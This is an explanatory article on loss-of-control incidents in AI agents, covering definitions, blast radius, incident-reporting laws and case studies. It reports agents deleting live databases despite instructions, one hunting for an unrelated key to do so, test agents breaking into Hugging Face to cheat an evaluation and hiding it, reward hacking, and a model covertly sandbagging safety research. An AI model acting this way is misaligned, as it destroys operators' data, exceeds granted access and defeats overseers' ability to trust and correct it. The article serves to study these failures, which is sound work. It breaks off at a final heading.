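# Loss-of-control incidents in AI agents, and whether the damage grows with capability

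## What is an AI agent, and what decides how much damage it can do?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an online account. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent asked to fix a slow website will read the server's logs, edit a file, restart the site, check the result and try something else if the site is still slow.

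AI agents can take actions that nobody wanted. Without an attacker directing them, they have deleted company databases, broken into other firms' systems and deceived strangers online. Some of these events happened in everyday use and others during tests by developers and evaluators. Researchers call them loss-of-control incidents. The damage depends partly on the model and at least as much on the accounts, keys and machines it can use.

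### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model for the next tool call. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, the scaffold reaches a limit or a person interrupts. METR, an independent testing organisation, uses this kind of loop in the evaluations (tests of a model's abilities or behaviour) for its ongoing measurement, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each attempt has a limit on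 time and on the amount of text.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning, and companies have used it for everything from a single prompt and reply to elaborate customer-support systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how control is divided between people and the system. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model picks between paths that a programmer wrote, or picks a function and its inputs. In a multi-step agent, people still decide which functions exist, while the system decides which to run, when, how, and whether to continue. A system at the top level writes new code and runs it "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents already write and run new code, so constraints, rather than a lack of ability, keep them below the top level. The paper concludes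 that developers should not build systems at that level, because the risk to people rises as users give up control. It bases this on a review of products and earlier literature, not on a count of incidents.

A chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone acts on it. An agent can put a wrong file name into a command and run it without anyone stepping in. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026), a guide for risk managers in finance, describes this as a move from prediction error to execution risk.

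Mistakes also build on each other, because the model uses the record of earlier steps to produce the next one. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each step and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of at least one error over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real agents do better than this because a failed command usually returns an error message and the model can try again. But in February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems. Some mistakes also produce no error message, such as a command that successfully deletes the wrong folder.

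Wrong actions can also come from misalignment, a system's consistent tendency to behave in ways its developers or users do not want. Every copy of a misaligned model shares this tendency, so running more copies repeats the fault, whereas random slips vary each time and so average out.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's check without doing what the task's designer intended. For example, an agent told to make a failing software test pass might edit the test instead of repairing the program. METR looks for reward hacking in its evaluation runs using keyword searches, language models and human reviewers. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a second-hand summary, METR judged in a May 2026 report that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

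The most recent figures on how long and how independently agents work come from internal deployment, meaning use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents at the company finished on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. These hours measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR notes about its own measurements. OpenAI also cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The September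 report in the same series, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), adds that over the preceding six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the typical long task at OpenAI was still a joint effort.

### What an agent may do and what it can do

An agent gets into other systems as any program does, by using an account, which is an identity the system recognises, or a key, which is a secret string of characters that works like a password for software. Each account or key has permissions that determine what its holder can technically do, such as read, change or delete a database. The database carries out any command that the key permits, regardless of whether an engineer or an agent sent it and what instructions the sender had.

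The sanctioned scope of a task is the set of actions and systems that the operator has allowed for it, through instructions or technical limits. Instructions are much weaker than technical limits. An instruction to work only on the test system becomes part of the text the model reads, where it makes some outputs more likely and others less. It can fail because the model misreads it or because it is thousands of lines back in a long run. If the agent's access key does not work on the live database, a command to that database fails whatever text the model produces.

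Permissions easily end up wider than the scope. An employee may lend an agent her own account, which opens everything she has needed in five years at the company, or a team may use one key for a whole cloud service because separate keys are a nuisance to manage. As long as the agent keeps to its instructions, nothing goes wrong and nobody has a reason to look at the gap. The gap can also widen during a task if the agent finds another key and uses it. Security specialists use the term "privilege escalation" for gaining permissions beyond those the operator granted. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) named privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the new risks of agentic AI when it released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

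Operators who want a firmer limit run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. If the agent wipes a disk there, it wipes a disposable copy. But a fully sealed sandbox is useless for many jobs. A programming task may require downloading software, and a research task may require the web. Every such opening connects the agent to something outside, so the access a task requires limits how much protection the sandbox can give.

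### Blast radius

In a hypothetical case, an online shop keeps its customers' records in a live database and made-up customers in a test database, where programmers try out changes. A programmer asks an agent to delete duplicate test customers and their stored copies. The agent writes the delete command but leaves out the condition that limits it to duplicates, so the command deletes every customer record and stored copy that the agent can open with its key.

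If the key gives access only to the test system, the mistaken command deletes 500 made-up customers, and a script recreates them in ten minutes. If it gives access to the live data and its backups, the same command deletes the records of 40,000 people and the backups the shop needs to restore them. Orders stop, staff rebuild the customer list from payment receipts and old emails, and some of it is never recovered. If the key gives access to the live data but not the backups, the shop closes for an afternoon, restores last night's copy and loses a day of changes. The model is equally capable and equally well aligned in all three cases.

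The difference is in the blast radius, which is everything one failure can damage before someone or something stops it, counted in systems, data, people and organisations. The term came to AI from reliability and security engineering. Chaos engineers, who deliberately break parts of a running system to test whether the rest copes, use it for the harm an experiment can do if it goes wrong. O'Reilly's chapter *Minimize Blast Radius* opens with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which began as a test of backup power, and recommends experiments that cause only minor trouble for a few customers. Cloud security uses the term more narrowly. Tenable's *Blast Radius (Cloud Security)*, a vendor's glossary entry, defines it as the furthest that harm can spread from a single compromised resource, typically a running program, an identity or a credential such as a key. Analysts work it out by mapping the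 resource's permissions and network connections, the data it can reach and the other services that trust it.

Tenable has an intruder in mind, but the map looks the same when the holder of the key is an agent that has gone wrong. It shows only the outer limit, though. How much of the area inside actually suffers also depends on speed, on the number of agents, on the time until someone stops them and on how much the owners can restore. A rough formula shows how these fit together:

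damage ≈ min(R, n × v × t) × (1 − r)

R is reach, the total that the agents' permissions let them touch; n is the number of agents; v is the speed at which each one does damage; t is the time until someone stops them; and r is the share of the damage that the owners can undo. The formula can't predict damage, because real damage does not come in one unit, but it does show when each component matters.

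In the shop, v is enormous. One command reaches everything the key opens within seconds, so the damage hits the ceiling R before even a one-minute alarm could help. Only a narrower key or a protected backup would have helped. Suppose instead that ten agents each send two mistaken messages a minute to strangers. If someone notices after an hour, 1,200 messages have gone out, compared with 100 after five minutes. Reach hardly limits the damage here, since the agents can write to anyone with an email address, and r is close to zero because nobody can unsend the messages, so limiting the damage depends on watching the agents.

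Both n and t have been changing. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's November report, each researcher used an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times the level in May, and two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. A person who supervises four fast agents can hardly read every step of each, so a higher n probably lengthens t as well. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, found in early 2026 that the agent's longest stretches of work without a stop in public use had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic inferred that better models were not the whole explanation. Users may read along and interrupt during such a stretch, so the agent is not necessarily unwatched for all 45 minutes. People may also miss a problem after the run ends, since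 work by OpenAI's agents that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Restoration is easy to overestimate. In *Design for Recovery*, Joyner, McCune and other Google engineers treat honest errors and deliberate attacks together, since both can leave a system that people must repair by hand, and they warn that the repair can also do harm. For example, going back to an older version of a program may bring back a security hole that the newer version had closed. A companion chapter from Google distinguishes recovery, fixing a system after it breaks, from resilience, continuing to work while part of it is failing. A second copy of a shop's database, already running, provides resilience against a crashed machine. But if that copy repeats every change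 made to the first, the agent's delete command erases the data in both, and recovery depends on a backup that the agent's key could not open.

The joint guidance that CISA announced, as quoted by TinyFish, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Backups cannot reverse every kind of damage, however. A backup can restore the shop's deleted records, but if the agent had posted those records on a public website, strangers could have copied them, and restoring the database would not remove the copies.

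## What counts as a loss-of-control incident?

A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI agent acts outside its sanctioned scope, with no attacker directing it, and its operators neither prevent the action nor promptly stop it. The online shop's agent causes such an incident when it deletes every customer record instead of only the duplicates. This would still be an incident if the agent's key only gave access to a test system with made-up customers, because the definition sets no minimum for damage, but the blast radius would be much smaller.

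Other definitions range from an agent's disobedience on a single task to the end of humanity. Older safety fields offer little help in choosing among them. In aviation, "loss of control" can mean that a plane has left its intended flightpath, and in cybersecurity, that outsiders have gained access to personal data. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed such uses in *The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and concluded that none of these fields has yet had to account for a system that might itself cause the loss of control.

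### Whether people can get control back

The UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 AI experts, which published its first thematic brief in September 2026, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". This is broad because failing at any one of the three is enough, so an agent that ignores its instructions qualifies even if anyone could have switched it off. "Reliably" is harder to apply to a single incident because it describes a standing ability. One wrong deletion shows that an operator failed to direct its agent once, but whether the operator can direct it reliably depends on why the deletion happened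 and how often it would happen again.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses almost the same wording. It describes the risk as coming from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). It also lists possible sources, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

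The *International AI Safety Report* has a much stricter definition. It covers AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", as Stix and colleagues quote it from the 2025 edition. They compare this definition with the EU code's using a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's entire live database after its user had told it not to change anything. The case arguably meets the EU code's definition, since the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not meet the report's, since regaining control was simple. The Hugging Face intrusion does not meet the report's definition either, because people stopped it.

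In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the US think tank IST, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) also treat loss of control as a hypothetical state, in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes. The definition does not specify whether the operator must have lost all three abilities or only one. If one is enough, a leak of customer records qualifies because nobody can revert it, even though the operator could switch the agent off at once.

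On this view, existing incidents are warning signs, which the paper grades from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated cases in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The scale assumes that incidents in tests are milder than those in real use. An evaluation in which agents break into an outside company is therefore hard to grade, because it takes place in a test, as at level 1, but involves the concealment and harm of level 4.

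Some writers also use "loss of control" for a gradual process that involves no incident. The House of Lords Library describes passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing AI systems. This may happen because the systems' decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because people trust automation too much, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. The process has no specific date, so it won't appear in a count of incidents. It still matters to the count, because a supervisor who no longer reads what her agents do will be late to discover that one has overstepped.

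### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues sort events into three grades. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can still contain it, though doing so is difficult and possibly very expensive. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

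An incident's grade depends on its severity and persistence. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly each suffers. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the system from doing more and halting any process it has already started. The paper compares this to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence is therefore different from irreversibility. A deletion that finishes in three seconds has almost no persistence, even if the records can never be recovered.

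The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a defensible boundary could be more than ten times lower.

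The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Of these, 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, more than 20 times the boundary, so every scenario on their graph lies beyond Deviation. One company's deleted database, by contrast, falls far below the boundary.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in the graph. The scenarios rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence, so the researchers used the same cost figure for both measures. Real incidents can score high on one and low on the other. If an agent posts 200 patients' medical records on a public website, few people suffer compared with a national emergency, but strangers may keep copying the records for years. A single cost figure hides that difference, which determines whether a faster alarm would help.

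### A test that ignores intent

All of these definitions require judging what people can still do. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, instead counts an event as an incident if a language-model agent, acting through tools, produced or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator had authorized. The agent's intent and the size of the damage don't matter. Bouke includes an event only if a primary source documents it, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a regulator.

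Within an incident, Bouke distinguishes attempts that the surrounding system blocked from those that took effect, which he calls scope escapes. If the shop's agent sends a delete command to the live database and the database rejects its key, the agent has made an out-of-scope attempt, but no scope escape has occurred. Bouke found 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026, and in 20 of them the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect. That proportion doesn't measure how often boundaries hold, because people rarely have a reason to publish a report about a blocked attempt.

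This test suits the study of past events better than the alternatives because two people with the same logs should usually agree on whether an action touched a forbidden system, though they could easily disagree about what the model was trying to do. But the test is only as reliable as the operator's definition of the scope. If a programmer types "clean up the customer data", nobody can tell from the logs whether deleting inactive accounts was out of scope.

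### Malfunction, misuse, hijacking and reward hacking

A malfunction counts as a loss-of-control incident only if it takes the agent outside its scope. Suppose the shop's agent merges two records of one customer and keeps the old address, so a parcel goes to the wrong house. The agent did its task badly but stayed within its scope. Deleting all the customer records would be outside its scope, even if that was also an accident.

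The cause of an incident still affects what happens as models improve. The UN panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, contrasts random mistakes with misalignment. Developers can often reduce mistakes by making a system more competent, but if the system is consistently working towards a goal that conflicts with the user's, better planning can make the unwanted behaviour stronger. Stix and colleagues likewise treat misalignment and what they call pure malfunctions as separate triggers that could each cause a loss of control. A definition that required a misaligned goal would leave out mistakes that do just as much damage.

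Misuse, where a person tells an agent to do harm and the agent obeys, should not count as loss of control. A thief who orders an agent to empty a bank account still controls it. If the developer's rules forbid the theft, the developer has failed to constrain its model, and a loose reading of the UN panel's definition would count that as loss of control. But that reading would include every successful crime with an AI tool, and the term would no longer help anyone find the cause.

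Hijacking lies between misuse and an agent's own overstepping. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in the web pages, emails or files that an agent reads for its work, and the model takes that text for an instruction. Control of the agent then passes from the operator to the attacker. Bouke's test depends only on the effect, so a hijacking seems to count as an incident. But there is good reason to count hijackings separately, because their number depends on how many attackers try and how hard, and a rise might reflect nothing about the agents' own tendencies. The distinction hardly matters for the blast radius, since an attacker who controls the shop's agent can delete exactly what the agent could have deleted by mistake.

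Reward hacking can happen entirely within a test. ImpossibleBench, one of the evaluations in Bouke's review, gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. An agent that does so has cheated but affected nothing outside the task, and Bouke classes this as a violation of the specification rather than an external effect. The same motive can lead to an incident if the shortcut involves somebody else's computer. According to the brief, the agents at OpenAI left their test environment to cheat on an evaluation.

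### What the law makes reportable

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and now in force, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The duty applies to companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a shop that loses its database to an agent does not have to report it.

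Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true;
- "loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

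The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of several listed things: given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law does not define "loss of control". In practice, whether an incident is reportable usually depends on whether anyone was injured. An agent that destroyed $900 million of data and hurt nobody would not be reportable unless it had also deceived its developer.

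State officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The clause on deception comes closest to covering it, since the UN panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes agents that cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. But that clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute does not explain how a developer would measure one. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, told Pho that settling for the narrower bill had been a mistake. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since called for an amendment that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could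 breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The bill text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word but shortens the deadline for reporting them to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report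 for the Carnegie Endowment.

The EU's AI Act also defines a reportable event by its outcome. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks they must assess and reduce. The EU therefore defines the risks a company must prepare for more broadly than the events it must report.

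Several bills in the US Congress would drop the requirement of harm, though none is law. In the July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which its sponsor has since revised, "loss of control of such model" is reportable with no injury and no minimum cost. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets this to mean that companies would have to report any escape from a test sandbox to the federal government within 72 hours. The writer is not a lawyer, and the interpretation depends on what "loss of control" means. PYMNTS reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Another Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios.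 Its definition of these scenarios includes any system that operates beyond its intended scope, which would cover the deletion of the shop's test customers.

From January 2027, California must publish an annual anonymised summary of reported incidents. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Because incidents below these thresholds don't have to be reported, a year with no reported incidents could still include many deleted databases and several break-ins.

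### Public use, internal use and evaluations

Agents overstep in public deployment, where customers use them for their own work, in internal deployment, and in evaluations. The word "deployed" fits some of these settings better than others. Some evaluations give the agent real-world access, either because the task requires it or because a flaw in the sandbox allows it.

Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. Internal use is therefore not deployment, but the law still covers it. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state. An incident report must state whether internal use was involved.

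Internal agents should count as deployed when judging damage, because whether a customer has bought an agent has little bearing on its risk. Internal agents do real work with real accounts for hours at a time, and they may hold keys to the developer's own research computers.

When evaluating an agent, testers sometimes switch safeguards off, choose tasks that cannot be finished within the rules, or run the same task many times to find rare behaviour. The share of test runs that go wrong therefore doesn't carry over to deployed agents. A count that mixes test and deployment incidents will exaggerate how often customers should expect trouble.

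But an evaluation can cause real damage. A company whose systems an agent breaks into has the same clean-up to do whether the agent was being tested or doing ordinary work. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, made this point about the Hugging Face case when he said it took place "in a real system, not a laboratory". Bouke counts incidents from all three settings alike, which is reasonable for a study of how boundaries fail. An evaluation in which an agent reaches outside systems is good evidence of what agents can do and how far the damage can spread, but poor evidence of how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

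### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ on five difficult cases. The answers in the table are judgements based on the wording, and no court or regulator has ruled on most of them.

| Case | UN panel: people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it | *International AI Safety Report*: no clear path to regaining control | Bouke: effect outside the sanctioned scope | SB 53: reportable |
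|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deletion stopped within minutes | Arguable | No | Yes | No |
| An action the key allowed and the instructions forbade | Probably | No | Yes, if instructions set the scope | No |
| Binance: thieves hijack an internal AI tool | Probably | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| Waymo: driverless cars enter a closed road | Arguable | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: a model quietly does worse work | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |

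When a programmer stops an agent minutes after it starts deleting customer records, whether she stopped it promptly depends on how fast it was working. If it was deleting records one at a time and she stopped it after three, she acted promptly, and the event is better described as a near miss. If one command erased the whole table in two seconds, stopping the agent four minutes later prevented nothing. "Promptly" has to mean before most of the damage is done, and a delete command may do that damage faster than any person can react. Stix and colleagues would call either version a Deviation.

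**An action counts as an incident if the agent's instructions forbade it, even if its permissions allowed it.** The deleted live database is an example. A security engineer might object that the agent didn't break into anything, since it had permission to run every command it sent. Bouke's definition allows this objection, because either the operator or the environment can define which actions are sanctioned. But if only permissions counted, an agent with administrator permissions could never overstep, and the operators who were most careless about granting permissions would have the fewest incidents.

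In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation found that they had hijacked an AI tool during the operation. The thieves controlled the tool, so it was never "outside of anyone's control" and the theft is not a loss-of-control incident. Yet the sum is far above both California's $1 billion threshold and the $1.4 billion threshold for Bounded loss of control, which shows that the size of a loss does not identify its cause. The theft is still useful evidence of what an internal tool can reach.

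Several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A car on a closed road is literally outside its permitted area. Bouke's count excludes it only because he limits the count to language-model agents that act through tools. That limit makes sense for comparing causes, since a car that misjudges a road closure has little in common with an agent that searches for a password. Waymo could also pause freeway rides across its whole fleet, so people could still stop the system even though they had failed to direct it.

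**The model that quietly did worse work.** OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that one of its models completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task was framed as safety research, against about 16% when a matched task was framed as capabilities work. The model did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The model used no forbidden system and stayed within its permissions, so nothing escaped by Bouke's test. Under the UN panel's definition, this is one of the clearest of the five cases, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its own model and did not know it. California's clause on deception might apply if the model was trying to defeat OpenAI's controls, but it is not clear that quietly doing poor work counts as trying to defeat them.

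Bouke's test clearly includes the deletion and leaves out the poor work. The UN panel's definition clearly includes the poor work, but it is unclear whether it covers the deletion. A sandbox or a narrower key could have contained the deletion, but neither would have helped OpenAI, because the harm was in work that the model had permission to do.

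## What have agents in everyday use done beyond their instructions?

Two cases in which coding agents deleted customers' data, one in July 2025 and one in April 2026, are unusually well documented because the customers wrote about them at length and the companies that ran the systems replied. In both cases, a small company was using a publicly deployed agent for its own work.

### Replit and the code freeze

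On the platform Replit, people build software by telling an AI agent what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days there working on an app for a database of business contacts. The agent was building the front end, the part users see, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

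Lemkin then told the agent to stop changing things, which he called a "code and action freeze". According to his company, SaaStr, there were eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it was only a written instruction, and the agent kept its access to the data. Lemkin had not realised that, at the time, each Replit app used a single database for both testing and live data. The access the agent used for ordinary development work therefore also let it destroy the live records.

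The agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, some database queries came back empty and the agent responded with destructive commands. That detail may rest on the agent's own answers, since Fortune (2025) lists it among the agent's admissions when Lemkin questioned it.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion. However, the same article reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on recovery, and a model without that documentation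 can easily give a confident wrong answer without trying to hide anything.

Almost every detail of the case comes from Lemkin or his company. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main claim on 20 July, when he posted that an agent doing development work had deleted live data. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Fortune says Lemkin restored the records and Fast Company says Replit did, but both report that the data was recovered. Replit's *Data recovery* help page now describes separate development and live databases, each with its own recovery method.

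### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service where programmers test changes. Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

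The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a key that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it also worked for deletions. In nine seconds, Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, along with the volume's backups, without requiring confirmation.

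The agent was working under two written rules. One, in capitals and with an expletive, was never to guess. The other prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so read literally, the second rule did not cover deleting cloud storage. The agent still exceeded its sanctioned scope, because its task was in staging and it used a key that nobody had given it for the job. This was privilege escalation, though the key had been left accessible and the agent did not have to break any security to get it.

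The next morning, people arrived at rental desks for their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover the missing data. On 27 April its chief executive told Crane that it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

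No supervisor could have stepped in within nine seconds. In terms of the damage formula, the outcome depended on the reach of the key and on how much the owners could undo. They eventually recovered nearly all of the lost data, but they could not reverse the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

Railway disputes parts of Crane's account. Crane wrote that every Railway key had full powers and could not be limited. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower keys existed and that this one was of the broadest type, but conceded that the process for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that all the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane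 wrote before the recovery, so he may have accurately reported what he could see.

Each side had something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed both Cursor and Railway, and Abdelwahab's post recommends Railway's own tools for agents. But they agree that the agent found the key, that it sent the deletion request without being told to, and that nothing blocked the request. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

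Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost live data in the same way. In a post on Railway's support forum, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer described deleting the wrong volume while trying to resolve a conflict between two. A Railway employee replied in a second thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The customer called the deletion their own mistake, so the weakness did not depend on an AI agent. The agent at PocketOS, though, had first searched for a key, which a person making a mistake in their own account doesn't do. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to these deletions.

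### What an agent's confession is worth

After both deletions, the users asked the agents for an explanation, and both gave answers that read like remorse. Replit's agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". The Cursor agent quoted its rules and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Press coverage emphasized these statements, and Landymore observed in Futurism that Crane's account relies heavily on what the AI wrote.

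The model generates an explanation of this kind as it does any other reply, by producing text that fits the record of the session, which now ends with the user's question. The explanation need not describe what produced the earlier command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* likewise warns that a system can generate a confession from patterns in its training data and the conversation without understanding the consequences of its actions.

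Lemkin's question to the agent, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, also contained the charge: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A question worded that way makes an admission likely, whatever the cause was. Lemkin could check at least one of the statements Replit's agent made afterward, the one about the rollback, and it was wrong. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him instead of relying on it.

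Parts of a confession can still be useful because they can be checked. The Cursor agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before the deletion, which could be checked against a log of the session. Crane compared the rules the agent quoted with Cursor's published wording and his own project's rules, and found them consistent. But the agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and nobody can tell from a log of its commands whether it made that guess.

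That claim matters because it would settle what sort of failure this was. If the model mistook the volume for a staging volume, it made a factual error that a more competent model might avoid. If it would have deleted the volume to get the task done even if it had known the volume was live, the fault is closer to misalignment. The model admitted both to guessing and to breaking rules, so its confession supports both readings. Better evidence would come from restarting the agent many times from just before the deletion with one detail changed, such as a clear label marking the volume as live. If the deletions stopped, the mistaken belief would be the more likely cause.

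### How failures change with autonomy

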